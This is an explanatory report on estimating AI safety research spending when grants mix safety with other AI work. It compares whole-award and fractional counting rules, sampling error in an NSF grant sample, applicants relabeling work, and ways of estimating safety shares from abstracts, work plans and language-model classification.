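# How to count grants and institutes that fund both AI safety and other AI research

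## Why does a safety spending total require splitting grants?

AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence systems reliable, understandable and controllable, and to keep them from causing serious harm. Governments, private foundations and AI companies pay for it, often through the same channels that fund other AI research, and no common record separates the two. Anyone who wants to know how much money goes to safety has to build a tally by adding up awards, funding programs or budgets.

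Many grants pay for both AI safety and other AI research. For example, a university lab might win $5M to build a more accurate vision model and to find out why such models fail in unfamiliar conditions. Counting the full $5M as safety spending would include money for ordinary model building, while leaving the grant out would omit its safety work. Splitting the grant avoids both errors, but someone has to estimate the split, and the estimate can be bad.

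Think tanks produce many of these tallies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* classifies grants from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) to see how the agency ranks trustworthy AI against its other AI work. *Spurring Science*, from CSET, a policy center at Georgetown University, also starts from individual AI grants, while *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) analyzes federal contracts. Forum researchers and funding platforms produce others for donors and grant seekers. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an Effective Altruism Forum post, breaks down one year of giving by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is a running digest of who funds the field. Government agencies count partly because legislatures require them to. The National Science and Technology Council's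 *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), a White House document, doubles as the annual report on AI research spending that Congress requires. Outside AI, the National Cancer Institute's *Reporting and Analysis of NCI Funded Research* describes such classification as a way to give Congress and the public budget information and to spot underfunded or emerging areas.

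These groups disagree on what safety covers. The Federation of American Scientists, for instance, includes fairness and privacy as well as robustness and interpretability (the study of how a model reaches its outputs). The problem of counting mixed grants arises under any definition.

### From a list of awards to a total

A safety spending total starts with a list of awards, programs or centers. An award is one sum that a funder gives a recipient for stated work, such as a grant or contract. A program is a funder's scheme for making many awards, such as NSF's Fairness in Artificial Intelligence. A center is one research institute, or one large award, that contains many projects. The unit of count is whichever of these the tally-maker classifies and adds up.

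SCSP (2024), a think tank that tracked five years of federal AI research funding, complained that there is no standardized, timely and accurate reporting, which limits understanding of the funding, particularly at the program level. Even good records can lead to double counting. NIH, the US agency that funds medical research, cautions its analysts that several application records can belong to one core grant, so counting records can count the same project more than once. Grant Witness' *Methods for Funding Curves* excludes subprojects from dollar totals because the parent award's value typically includes them already, but includes them when counting grants. Private funders also give to other funders, so their totals can overlap. Manifund notes that a donation from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in its table, to the training organization BlueDot Impact may appear in both rows, though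 it does not expect this to change the overall picture much.

Next the tally-maker decides which awards are eligible. This means fixing the years, the agencies and the types of award, and then striking out whatever has no safety content under the chosen definition. Each surviving award gets a safety share, the fraction of its money that goes to safety research, from 0 to 1. Multiply each share by the award's value, add the products, and the result is the tally:

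*T* = Σ (*s*ᵢ × *v*ᵢ)

where *v*ᵢ is the value of award *i* and *s*ᵢ is its safety share.

The formula suggests that splitting grants is not optional, though people sometimes present it as a refinement to make if the data are good enough. Whole-award counting, which adds an award's full value or none of it, sets every share to 0 or 1. Its two main forms are the any-focus rule, which sets the share to 1 for every award that has safety among its aims, however minor, and the primary-purpose rule, which sets it to 1 only where safety is the main aim and to 0 otherwise. Fractional counting also allows shares between 0 and 1. Someone who counts a mixed-purpose grant without splitting it has therefore still assigned it a share, and that share is certainly wrong, even if nobody knows by how much.

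### Three awards, three totals

Suppose a funder made three awards: $1M for work that is 80 percent safety, $1M for work that is 30 percent safety, and $20M for work that is 10 percent safety.

| Award | Value | Safety share | Any-focus rule | Primary-purpose rule | Fractional counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1M | 80% | $1M | $1M | $0.8M |
| B | $1M | 30% | $1M | $0 | $0.3M |
| C | $20M | 10% | $20M | $0 | $2.0M |
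| Total | $22M | | $22M | $1M | $3.1M |

Nothing differs between the last three columns except the counting rule, and the largest total is 22 times the smallest.

Award C accounts for $18M of the $18.9M by which the any-focus total exceeds the fractional one. Without C, the totals are $2M under the any-focus rule, $1M under the primary-purpose rule and $1.1M under the fractional rule, and few readers would care about the differences. The primary-purpose rule undercounts the same award. It excludes C's $2M of safety work, which is more than A and B contribute together, because the other $18M went elsewhere.

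Fractional counting also depends on award C. If C's true share is 5 percent, the total should be $2.1M; if it is 15 percent, the total should be $4.1M. That range is wide, but much narrower than $1M to $22M. A five-point error on award A moves the total by only $50,000. The effect of an error equals the error in the share times the value of the award, so effort spent on estimating shares should go to the biggest awards first.

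Awards with some safety content are worth $22M in all, and awards mainly about safety are worth $1M. Neither figure is the amount spent on safety, so neither should be used to calculate safety's share of a larger total. As a fraction of the funder's $22M, safety comes to 100 percent under the any-focus rule, about 5 percent under the primary-purpose rule and 14 percent under fractional counting. The 100 percent figure looks absurd because the same rule could also count the full $22M as other research, and the two categories would then sum to $44M. Counts of scientific papers have the same problem when a paper has several authors. Bibliometrics Quick Notes' *Fractional Counting* gives the usual remedy for a paper with four authors, which is to credit each with a quarter of a paper instead of a whole one.

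Real budgets can resemble award C. The National Science and Technology Council's supplement sorts $7.8 billion of proposed federal computing research for fiscal year 2026 into twelve areas, one of which is AI. This covers AI as a whole, not AI safety, but the arithmetic is the same. NITRD, the program that coordinates this research, separates "Core AI," where AI is the primary emphasis, from an "AI Crosscut" of work with a different primary emphasis. Core AI comes to $1,834.0M. The AI portions that agencies report from the other areas add $988.8M, for a total of just over $2.8 billion. All eleven other areas include some AI work, so applying an any-focus rule to whole areas would count the entire $7.8 billion as AI. That would include all $1,071.3M of the electronics area, which contains only $2.3M of AI work.

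The rule for splitting grants sometimes makes little difference. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* covers 89 organizations that the fund recommended for money, and it groups AI safety with other AI work in a single AI category. Counting only the organizations that work mainly or wholly on AI gives $28.2M, while counting in full every organization with AI among its areas gives $30.6M, about 9 percent more. The gap is small because most of the recipients that worked on AI did little else. But for the post's smallest category, global catastrophic risks other than AI and biological ones, the same two rules give $30,000 and $292,000. The post's best guess for each category is the average of the two figures, which is equivalent to counting half of each mixed recipient's funding.

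### Separate aims and joint aims

The meaning of a grant's safety share depends on how its safety work relates to its other AI research. In the easy case, a single grant pays for two teams with separate aims, one that builds models and one that tests them for dangerous failures. Each team has its own salaries and equipment, so the grant has a definite safety share. That share may be hard to learn from outside, but someone with the lab's accounts could calculate it.

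Federal cost accounting covers a similar problem, a cost that benefits two awards at once. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), the institution must divide the cost according to the benefit to each award if the proportions "can be determined without undue effort or cost." The University of North Texas' *Cost Allocation* gives the example of a lab that buys 12 gallons of solution and uses 3 on one award and 9 on another. The lab charges 25 percent of the cost to the first award and 75 percent to the second.

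A single experiment can also serve both aims. One of the Federation of American Scientists' examples of an overlapping grant is a project that introduces a method with better benchmark performance "while also being more interpretable." The same researchers get both results from the same training jobs. In the two-team award, closing the safety team would reduce the cost by that team's budget. Here, dropping either the interpretability aim or the performance aim might not reduce the cost at all. Spending that serves two aims and can't be traced to either alone is a joint cost.

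Better records will not determine how to split a joint cost. The federal rule largely reflects this by letting institutions divide the cost of interrelated work "on any reasonable documented basis," in the text that Truman State University reproduces. Accountants have several methods for dividing joint costs, and these can give different answers for the same experiment. One person might assign it a safety share of 0.3 and another 0.5, and neither would be wrong as long as each documented the basis.

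Many awards presumably include both costs that can be traced to one kind of research and costs that can't. For example, a safety team and another AI team may have separate payrolls but share a computing cluster, so only the payroll can be split from the records. The Federation of American Scientists put university computing clusters under "capabilities," its category for work that makes AI systems more competent. This convention is defensible, but it counts none of the clusters' cost as safety spending, even though safety researchers may well use them.

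### What the tally-maker has to choose

Once the definition of safety is fixed, three choices remain. One is whether to count awards whole or by fractions, and award C shows how much this choice can change the total.

Anyone compiling a total must also decide how to estimate the share of each grant to count. They can read what the recipient promised to do, ask the funder, or apply a standard percentage to a whole class of awards. The published figures don't always show which method was used. In the National Science and Technology Council's tables, NIH's AI portion of its large-scale data management research works out at 40.3 percent in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, although the budget for that research falls from $1,328.4M to $802.3M over the period. This suggests that someone set the percentage once and applied it to each year's budget, rather than classifying the awards again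 each year. (The later two years are an estimate and a budget request, so there may have been no complete set of awards to classify.) The percentage could still be a good estimate, but three years of figures calculated this way provide only one year's worth of evidence about the share.

The last choice is the unit of count, which interacts with the other two. Suppose award C is a center with ten $2M projects, one purely on safety and nine unrelated to it. Counted as a center, C adds $20M to the safety total under the any-focus rule, nothing under the primary-purpose rule and $2M under fractional counting. Counted project by project, it adds $2M under all three, so no project's funding has to be split. This works only because the safety research is in its own project. If all ten projects instead mixed safety with other aims, each with a 10 percent safety share, counting by project would still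 give $20M, zero and $2M under the three rules.

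## What happens to the total when awards are counted whole?

The any-focus rule counts the full value of every award that includes any safety work, so its total exceeds the fractional total by exactly the amount those awards spend on other things. The primary-purpose rule includes some money that went to other research and leaves out some that went to safety, so its total is right only if the two amounts are equal.

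### When the two errors cancel

Call the awards that pass the primary-purpose test "included" and the rest "excluded." The primary-purpose total, *P*, is the full value of the included awards. The fractional total, *F*, is the safety money in the included awards plus the safety money in the excluded ones. Subtract *F* from *P* and the safety money in the included awards drops out:

*P* − *F* = Σ(included) (1 − *s*ᵢ) × *v*ᵢ − Σ(excluded) *s*ᵢ × *v*ᵢ

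The two totals agree when the non-safety money in included awards equals the safety money in excluded ones.

Suppose a funder's mainly-safety awards total $10M and average 80 percent safety, so they contain $2M of other research. If its remaining mixed awards also total $10M and average 20 percent safety, they contain $2M of safety work, and the primary-purpose and fractional totals are both $10M. If the mixed awards instead total $100M and average 5 percent safety, they contain $5M of safety work, so the fractional total rises to $13M while the primary-purpose total stays at $10M. The primary-purpose rule undercounts safety work in this way whenever many awards, or a few very large ones like award C in the earlier example, have a small safety part.

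The primary-purpose rule can also overstate the total. If a funder's only awards add up to $10M and each is 60 percent safety, both whole-award rules give $10M, while fractional counting gives $6M. Because the true amount can be lower than the primary-purpose total, it is a mistake to publish the any-focus and primary-purpose totals as a range and assume that the true amount lies between them. The any-focus total is still an upper bound if the tally-maker has found all the safety aims.

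Over a large set of awards, the errors would roughly cancel if safety shares were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and were unrelated to award size, because the included awards would average 75 percent safety and the excluded ones 25 percent. There is no obvious reason to expect this of real awards, and collecting more of them doesn't help if the funder's portfolio is lopsided. Safety can also be an award's main aim without receiving most of the money. An award split 40/30/30 among three aims counts in full if safety gets the 40 percent. Even when the total is right, the figures for individual recipients are still wrong, so they can't support a ranking of labs.

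### The count of NSF computing grants

In 2023 the Federation of American Scientists applied both rules to one set of AI grants, awarded in fiscal years 2018–2022 by NSF's computing directorate (CISE), the agency's main funder of AI research. It studied "trustworthy AI," which it defined for both counts as four research directions: interpretability, robustness and safety, fairness, and privacy preservation.

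The Federation started with a keyword search of NSF's public award database. The terms were "artificial intelligence," "machine learning," "computer vision," "natural language processing" and "reinforcement learning," plus the usual abbreviations. This returned about 1,000 awards for each fiscal year, many of which had little to do with AI. The Federation accepted the false hits because it wanted to miss as few AI awards as possible and could remove the others by hand. (The list doesn't include "deep learning" or "neural network," so an abstract that used only those terms could have escaped.)

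It then gave every award a random number and kept the 100 with the smallest numbers in each year, for a sample of 500. Staff read each award's title and abstract and assigned it a primary research direction. The options were the four trustworthy directions, "capabilities," "applications" of existing AI methods to other fields, and "other" for awards that weren't about AI. Some awards also received a secondary or tertiary direction. For example, the overlapping project described earlier would have capabilities as its primary direction and interpretability as its secondary one.

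When only primary directions are counted, trustworthy AI usually made up about 10 to 15 percent of the directorate's AI funding each year. Robustness and safety accounted for about 6 percent, and interpretability and fairness for around 2 percent each. Privacy grew from almost nothing in 2018 to about 5 percent in 2022 according to the Federation's summary, or over 6 percent according to its detailed findings. When every award with at least a partial focus on trustworthy AI is counted, the share was roughly 18 percent over the five years combined.

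In this report's terms, the 10 to 15 percent is a primary-purpose figure and the 18 percent is an any-focus figure. The any-focus total is between 20 and 80 percent larger, depending on where the five-year average for primary focus falls within its range. The true gap may be wider. A more thorough search for minor safety aims would probably have raised the 18 percent figure, because the Federation gave secondary labels only to awards that stood out as having several objectives, and it couldn't see aims that appear in the full application but not in the abstract.

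The fractional total is unknown because the labels rank an award's aims but don't show how much money each aim received. The condition derived above still allows a rough check. If the primary-focus figure is 12.5 percent, another 5.5 percent of AI funds went to awards where trustworthy AI was only a secondary or tertiary aim. If 30 percent of that money went to trustworthy AI, it would amount to about 1.7 percent of AI funds. The primary-purpose total would then be right if about 13 percent of the money in the awards it includes went to other research, which doesn't seem far-fetched. The any-focus total would be right only if all the mixed awards were wholly about trustworthy AI.

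### How large is the sampling error?

The Federation chose 100 awards a year because that was manageable by hand, and said it did not expect a sample two or three times as large to change the proportions massively. It also asked readers to treat its estimates cautiously, which is especially warranted for the yearly figures.

The percentages are based on fewer than 100 awards a year, because sampled awards that weren't AI research were excluded. The Federation doesn't give the number excluded in its write-up, so the table below covers three possibilities. It shows approximate 95 percent margins of error, calculated as 1.96 standard errors for a simple random sample, using 12.5 percent as the primary-focus share and 5.5 percent as the share with only a secondary or tertiary focus.

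| AI awards in each year's sample | One year's primary-focus share | Difference between two years | Difference between the two rules in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±6.5 points | ±9.2 points | ±4.5 points |
| 70 | ±7.7 points | ±11.0 points | ±5.3 points |
| 50 | ±9.2 points | ±13.0 points | ±6.3 points |

These margins are probably too small. They treat all awards as the same size, whereas the Federation estimated shares of money, and one large award can move those a lot. If the standard deviation of award sizes equals their average, the margins grow by about 40 percent. With 50 AI awards, a single year's figure would then be 12.5 percent give or take 13 points, at which stage the formula is no longer much use except as a warning. (Sampling a tenth of the awards from a finite list narrows the margins slightly, by about 5 percent.)

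Pooling the five years gives 250 to 500 AI awards, which narrows the margin of error on the 18 percent figure to roughly 3 to 5 points, before allowing for unequal award sizes.

The Federation saw no trend in the overall share and concluded that there had been no dramatic shifts. That is fair, but samples this small could easily fail to show a rise from 10 to 15 percent. The growth in privacy research is also less certain than it looks. If 50 of each year's awards were about AI and all were the same size, 6 percent would be three awards. If nothing had changed between 2018 and 2022 and three privacy awards were spread at random over the two samples, there would still be about a one in eight chance that all three would fall in the later one. The Federation placed the upturn around fiscal year 2020, and growth over several years is better evidence than two endpoints, but it could not explain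 the cause.

### Comparing rules is safer than comparing years

The differences in the table's last column have the smallest margins of error of the three columns because both rules count from the same sample of awards. Every award in the primary-focus figure is also in the partial-focus figure, so the difference can't be negative and depends only on awards where trustworthy AI is a secondary or tertiary aim. If the sample happens to include an unusual number of mainly-safety awards, both figures rise together and the difference doesn't change. Over all five years, the margin on the difference falls to between 2 and 3 points.

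A comparison between years lacks this protection because each year's figure is a random draw, and the errors in both add to the uncertainty. Researchers also change their vocabulary over time, so the same keywords may match a different part of the field in 2022 than in 2018.

Using one sample doesn't remove mistakes in reading the abstracts. The difference between the rules depends on whether someone noticed a secondary aim and judged it worth a label, and the Federation acknowledged that deciding which objectives were most central is subjective. Another reader could get a noticeably different result from the same 500 abstracts.

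These findings cover awards made by 2022, and nobody seems to have repeated the count since. ExecutiveGov (2024) reported the release of a federal progress report on trustworthy AI research covering 2020–2024, but that document's stated purpose is to summarize research activities, not to classify a sample of awards. Applying the old percentages to today's budgets would be risky, partly because AI funding is shifting between directorates. For fiscal year 2026, NSF requested $284.54M for AI in its computing directorate, down from $342.18M in its 2024 plan, while AI funding in the biology directorate was to rise from $20M to $50M, growth that a new count limited to computing would miss.

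### Why anyone counts awards whole

The OECD's *Government budget allocations for R&D* (2015), a chapter of the international manual for research statistics, supports the primary-purpose rule. It recommends classifying government research budgets by primary objective. For example, if a defense ministry pays to develop fuel cells for remote military posts, the research counts as defense, even though it is about energy. Another example is an aircraft project that a government funds mainly for military reasons but also to help exports and civil aviation. A country may record all these aims in its own system, but it should report the project internationally under the main one.

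The OECD gives two reasons for classifying spending by its primary objective. The statistics are meant to document what governments are trying to achieve, and the primary objective is the best guide to that. It is also what researchers who receive the money are least able to report, so it makes sense to take it from the budget. The rule also puts each dollar in only one category, so the categories add up to the whole. Someone who wants to know how a funder ranks safety among its priorities could reasonably choose this rule for the same reasons.

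But the rule leaves out relevant work that a funder supports under another heading. The OECD's *Government support and policies for sustainable innovation* says its statistics on energy and the environment exclude relevant research if an aim such as defense or transportation better represents the funder's intention. Counted by primary objective, energy and the environment received less than 7 percent of the research budget in the median OECD country in 2023. When the OECD instead counted individual projects relevant to energy and environmental goals, they made up about 20 percent of project funding. The counting rule can't explain the whole difference, because the first figure is a median of national budgets and the second comes from project records in 19 countries and EU programs. Still, many of the projects the OECD found relevant also served health or industrial competitiveness, and a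 primary-purpose count tends to miss such projects.

The any-focus rule is appealing mainly because it's simple and easy to check. An award counts if its abstract states a safety aim, so nobody has to decide which of two aims matters more, and anyone can check the decision by reading the abstract. The rule also helps people who want a list of every project with some safety work, perhaps to find collaborators or to see which labs have relevant experience. But the total value of the awards on that list shouldn't be called safety spending, because some of them also fund other research.

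### What happens when applicants know the rule

If mentioning safety makes a whole award count, people have a reason to add mentions. Under the any-focus rule, one sentence about safety in a $5M proposal for ordinary model building can add $5M to the total.

Something similar seems to have happened at NSF with a different label. In 2024 the Republican minority on the US Senate Commerce Committee, in *New Cruz Investigation Reveals How Biden-Harris Diverted Billions from Scientific Research*, listed 3,483 NSF grants, worth over $2.05 billion, as promoting diversity, equity and inclusion or what it called neo-Marxist perspectives. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science*, found that most of the misclassified grants proposed ordinary research and then closed with a promise of some benefit to women or minorities. One computer science project,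 for instance, ended with an outreach program for schools. A closing line like this can bring a whole award into the total. The blog's author suspects that applicants had been told they would lose marks without one.

Applicants' incentive to include the sentence can also reverse. According to the University of Florida's *Inside the Federal Keywords that Canceled Billions in Research Funding*, NSF told a court that the search terms it used in terminating grants came from the Senate report. Applicants now have a reason to delete the sentence, and a tally that relied on it would fall even if the research stayed the same.

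Climate aid provides a longer record. Donor governments mark a project's climate objective as "principal" if it is fundamental to the project and "significant" if it is stated but the project has another main purpose. Devex's *Study highlights rise in 'climate finance' for non-climate projects* reports that after rich countries set a goal in 2009 of $100 billion a year in climate finance, funding for projects where climate was not the fundamental motivation rose tenfold, while funding for projects with a principal climate objective tripled. Development Initiatives' *Climate finance* reports that the share of bilateral aid with either marker rose from 7 to 27 percent, and cites a study that found projects relabeled as climate finance halfway through. The Center for Global Development argues that much of the recent increase in aid marked for cutting emissions came from relabeling existing activity,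 but acknowledges that some of this may reflect donors adapting ordinary projects to suit climate goals, which might be a good thing.

The comparison with AI grants isn't exact. Donor governments marked their own projects to meet their own pledge, whereas the Federation is a think tank with no grants to award, and it counted abstracts that researchers had already written. Nobody was paying those researchers to use the label, though they may have had some reason to mention trustworthiness, since federal AI strategies had been stressing it since 2016.

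That could change if NSF adopted one of the Federation's own recommendations. The Federation suggested that NSF consider asking every AI applicant for a separate statement on how the project contributes to trustworthy AI, and telling reviewers to favor projects with potential benefits. This might improve the research, but it would also put a safety statement in every AI proposal. An any-focus count based on those proposals would then approach 100 percent of AI funding, whatever the researchers did.

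Defenders of the any-focus rule can reply that a passing mention shouldn't qualify. Development Initiatives similarly argues that the climate markers' requirement for an explicitly stated objective helps keep out projects that donors have merely adjusted to do less harm. Many of the Federation's abstracts described efforts to include researchers from underrepresented groups, but it did not count these as fairness research because they had nothing to do with how a model behaves. This reply works against stray sentences in a one-time count, but it is less convincing where money or a public target depends on the label. An explicit objective is also just a sentence, and the climate markers required one throughout the period in which marked aid grew so quickly.

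The primary-purpose rule is harder to game because an applicant would have to present the whole project as safety research, and reviewers would presumably notice if it wasn't. But it gives funders no credit for safety work inside a larger project. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting of NSF-funded safety researchers and others in the field, recommends making safety "a first-class design objective" in learning algorithms and architectures. If a funder followed this advice by adding safety work to its big model-building awards, its primary-purpose total would not change. The funder could raise the total by moving the same work into separate safety awards, even if the research was better done within the larger projects.

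## How is a safety share estimated from abstracts and deliverables?

Fractional counting requires a safety share for every mixed-purpose award. The public record of an award usually includes a title, a value and an abstract. It sometimes also lists deliverables, meaning the reports, datasets and software the recipient has promised to produce.

Methods for estimating a safety share from abstracts and deliverables are easiest to compare on a single award. In the earlier example, a lab wins $5M for vision research. Suppose the abstract names four aims: to build a more accurate vision model, to reduce the computing power it needs, to find out why such models fail in unfamiliar conditions, and to test the model on medical scans. Only the study of failures counts as safety here. Because the award is invented, it can include staffing figures that real records often leave out.

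### Equal splits

The quickest method is to divide the money equally among the aims in the abstract, without judging which is bigger. The study of failures is one of four aims, so its share is 25 percent, or $1.25M.

British health funders use the Health Research Classification System (HRCS) to split billions of pounds this way. It describes each award by research activity, such as prevention or treatment development, and by health category, such as cancer or stroke. *UK Health Research Analysis 2022*, the fifth national count by the UKCRC, a partnership of research funders, applies the system to 18,023 awards worth £2.79 billion. A coder may give an award up to two research activities (four for a large program) and up to five health categories. The Medical Research Council (MRC), which compiled the analysis, listed the same limits in January 2026. The analysts divide each award equally among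 all its combinations of activity and category, so a £10,000 award with two activities and two health categories becomes four lines of £2,500.

Splitting an award equally among its codes ignores how much of the work each code describes. In *A 10-year impact assessment of the Efficacy and Mechanism Evaluation (EME) programme*, an award with four health codes counts as 25 percent for each, "irrespective of the 'actual' relevance."

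The limits also restrict which shares are possible. A health category can receive 100, 50, 33, 25 or 20 percent of an award, or nothing. In an ordinary award, a research activity can receive only 100 percent, 50 percent or nothing. If a tally-maker treated safety like a health category, the earlier $20M award with a 10 percent safety share would add either nothing or at least $4M, instead of the correct $2M. Dimensions, the research database whose software coded roughly half of the awards in the 2022 analysis, gives a maximum of four health categories in *What is the background behind the Health Research Classification System (HRCS)?*, while UKCRC gives five. Under the lower limit, an award that covers five diseases equally would lose one of them, and the other four would each rise from 20 to 25 percent.

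To keep minor topics from getting equal shares, UKCRC has coders capture an award's central aim, its "centre of gravity," rather than every facet or possible outcome. This prevents a passing mention from being assigned half the money, but it can also remove a small safety aim altogether. That tradeoff is sensible for a national picture of health spending but probably worse for AI safety.

Some funders let applicants classify their own projects. The British Heart Foundation's *Classification of research* asks applicants to pick the one research activity code that best describes their project, so they are in effect applying a primary-purpose rule.

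Cancer funders use a related scheme, the Common Scientific Outline, which the International Cancer Research Partnership maintains. The British activity codes are modeled on it. CCRA (2025), an alliance of Canadian cancer research funders, describes the outline as having 34 codes in six broad areas. Under the guidance in the version that the US Department of Defense distributes, coders should use the code for new model systems, such as cell cultures or computer simulations, only if creating the model is the focus of the award. If the model is just a tool, they should code the research it serves. This rule would carry over well to AI. A lab that develops a new interpretability method would get a safety share for it, while a lab that uses an existing method to improve accuracy would not.

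UKCRC also leaves £1.38 billion of "indirect" funding, mostly for infrastructure, out of its coded total because nobody can meaningfully attribute it to particular health areas. The Federation of American Scientists counted university computing clusters as capabilities research, but a count of AI funding could likewise report them on a separate line.

### Splits by rank

An equal split across aims assigns as much money to the medical scans as to the main model. Ranking the aims avoids this, but only if a formula converts the ranks into percentages. The Federation's primary, secondary and tertiary labels have no such formula.

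There are at least two natural formulas. With *n* aims, linear weights give the aim in position *r* a share of

(*n* + 1 − *r*) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*)

which for four aims is 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. Reciprocal weights are proportional to 1/*r*, which gives about 48, 24, 16 and 12 percent. If the study of failures ranks second in the vision award, its share is 30 percent under linear weights and 24 percent under reciprocal ones.

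No evidence supports either formula. Ranks show the order of the aims but not the distance between them, so an award split 51/49 between two aims looks the same as one split 95/5. The share also depends on how many minor aims the abstract includes. If the abstract named only the accurate model and the study of failures, both formulas would give safety 33 percent. Two extra sentences about computing cost and medical scans lower that to 30 or 24 percent, even if they describe almost no spending. Governments that fix a weight for every secondary aim, such as 40 percent, avoid this dependence on the number of minor aims, but they still can't distinguish a 51/49 split from a 95/5 one.

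### A reader's percentage

A person who reads about the award can estimate the percentage directly. The National Cancer Institute (NCI) has done this for its own portfolio under the name "percent relevance," meaning the portion of a project that focuses on a given category. According to NCI's *Frequently Asked Questions*, someone with scientific expertise reads the entire proposal, chooses the categories and judges what portion of the project is relevant to each. For research in the institute's own laboratories, the lead scientists review their projects and set the percentages once a year.

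These percentages may overlap, and NCI does not intend them to add up to 100. Overlap makes sense when measuring relevance, because an experiment that makes a model both more accurate and more interpretable could be fully relevant to both goals. But a funding total should include each dollar only once. One remedy is to divide each percentage by the sum of the percentages, though relevance is only one reasonable basis for dividing a joint cost. If a reader judges an award 60 percent relevant to safety and 90 percent relevant to other AI research, the safety share becomes 60/150, or 40 percent.

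People outside the funder who count grants rarely have the whole proposal, but they can write down what counts as evidence before they start reading. The Chao Family Comprehensive Cancer Center (2023), at the University of California, Irvine, judges a grant's relevance to cancer by checking for cancer terms in the title, abstract, public health statement and project terms, and by considering whether the funder supports only cancer research. A similar rule for AI could assign a safety share of 1 to awards from funders that support only safety, leaving more time to read awards from other funders.

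People counting grants can also ask the funder about doubtful cases. For GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, team members independently judged research projects using abstracts or grant applications. They then discussed the questionable ones with officials from the funding agencies and changed some decisions when the officials gave them more supporting information.

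Carter, Sherbon and Viney (2016), in *United Kingdom health research analyses and the benefits of shared data*, put coding under the Health Research Classification System (HRCS) at about 12 minutes per award. At that pace, one reader could code 500 awards in 100 hours, and having a second reader code them all too would bring the total to 200 hours. The British funders had two people code every award in their first analysis, dropped double coding in the second, and brought it back for over 30 percent of awards in the third, in 2014. The cost per award fell from £19.36 to £4.75 over the three rounds, in 2014 prices. Less double coding was only one reason for the fall, because the first round also included converting paper records to electronic ones.

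### A language model's percentage

Language models can read far more abstracts than people can. In *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini the title, abstract and project terms of 58,746 biomedical projects that NIH funded in fiscal year 2025. They asked it to pick out projects in which AI had a substantive role, rather than general computing or statistical support. It selected 9,363, or 15.9 percent.

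This is still whole-award counting, because the model gave each project a yes-or-no label. Nananukul and Kejriwal report that AI projects received 13.4 percent more funding than the others. If that compares average funding per project, the AI projects received about 17.7 percent of the money. Much of that money may pay for patients and lab work, so 17.7 percent isn't the share NIH spends on AI.

A tally-maker could instead ask the model for a percentage. This would cost little and be easy to reproduce with the same model and prompt. But the model is given the same abstract as a human reader, and it can't recover spending figures that the abstract doesn't contain.

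A model trained on human decisions also reproduces their faults. NIHR, a large public funder of health research in the UK, has released a classifier for HRCS research activities. NIHR warns that the classifier's performance depends on how consistently people coded past awards, so it struggles with categories that people find difficult. It may also cut off long abstracts. NIHR advises testing it only on awards that started in 2023 or later, because the training data run to 2022 and including older awards would overstate its performance.

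Automated coding may be good enough for large totals. Based on a comparison in the appendices of its *UK Health Research Analysis 2018* (2020), UKCRC considers automated coding broadly comparable to manual coding at the national level, but urges more care with specific codes. An AI safety tally is closer to a specific code than to a national total.

### Deliverables, work packages and person-months

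A project's work plan can give more information than its abstract. It often divides the research into work packages, each with its own tasks, staff and deliverables. The EU's Horizon Europe program requires such plans, and its public CORDIS database lists many of the deliverables. Person-months, each equal to one person's full-time work for a month, are usually a better guide to cost than abstracts or deliverables, but public records often omit them. NSF's award search, for example, makes only the title and abstract readily viewable.

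Suppose the vision award has this work plan:

| Work package | Deliverables | Person-months |
|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy and computing cost | 11 | 210 |
| Study of failures | 3 | 120 |
| Medical scans | 2 | 40 |
| Management and publicity | 4 | 30 |
| Total | 20 | 400 |

Management serves the whole project, so it makes sense to leave it out and calculate safety's share of the rest. By deliverables the share is 3/16, or 19 percent. By work packages it is one in three, and by person-months it is 120/370, or 32 percent. (If a tally-maker forgot to remove management, the deliverables figure would drop to 15 percent because the project has to produce a website and three progress reports.)

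Counting deliverables gives a low figure here because the study of failures produces a few long reports, while the modeling team releases new software every few months. The opposite could easily happen in another project. A deliverable may represent a week's work or two years' work, and the list doesn't show which. Counting them is therefore a fallback for when person-months are unavailable, and anyone who uses it should at least read the titles and exclude routine paperwork.

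Person-months are also an imperfect measure because they leave out equipment and computing. If $1M of the $5M pays for computing and all of it goes to model building, the study of failures gets 32 percent of the remaining $4M, or about $1.3M. The safety share of the whole award then falls to 26 percent.

The table below compares the methods. It omits the percentages given by human readers and language models because nobody can calculate them in advance.

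| Method | Safety share | Safety money |
|---|---|---|
| HRCS-style coding, one activity (the main aim) | 0% | $0 |
| Deliverables | 19% | $0.94M |
| Ranks, reciprocal weights | 24% | $1.20M |
| Equal split among four aims | 25% | $1.25M |
| Person-months, adjusted for computing | 26% | $1.30M |
| Ranks, linear weights | 30% | $1.50M |
| Person-months | 32% | $1.62M |
| Work packages | 33% | $1.67M |
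| HRCS-style coding, two activities | 50% | $2.50M |
| Any-focus rule | 100% | $5.00M |

Seven of the ten figures fall between $0.94M and $1.67M. The outliers come from rules that allow only a few possible shares. A different invented work plan would give a different spread, and the equal split could look very poor if the safety team were tiny. For example, if 110 of the team's 120 person-months went to the modelers instead, the equal split would still give a safety share of 25 percent, while the person-month share would be under 3 percent.

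### What abstracts leave out

Researchers write abstracts partly to persuade. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite recent work that found a positive association between promotional language in applications and funding success. An aim that receives very little of the budget can still take up a third of the abstract because it sounds good.

Abstracts also omit aims that appear in the full application. Applicants might plan months of testing for dangerous failures in a modeling project but leave the tests out of a 300-word abstract because they consider them routine. Such omissions lower the estimated safety share, while promotional mentions of safety raise it. There is no good reason to expect these errors to cancel out, and which is larger may depend on how much the funder favors safety work that year.

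Some abstracts have too little detail to use. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026), a study of funded education research, labeled 8,614 proposals and dropped about 100 others, some because the text gave too little information. UKCRC likewise reports £82M of awards that were clearly about health but too vague to classify. A safety tally should list such awards separately, because giving them a share of zero would treat missing information as evidence of no safety work.

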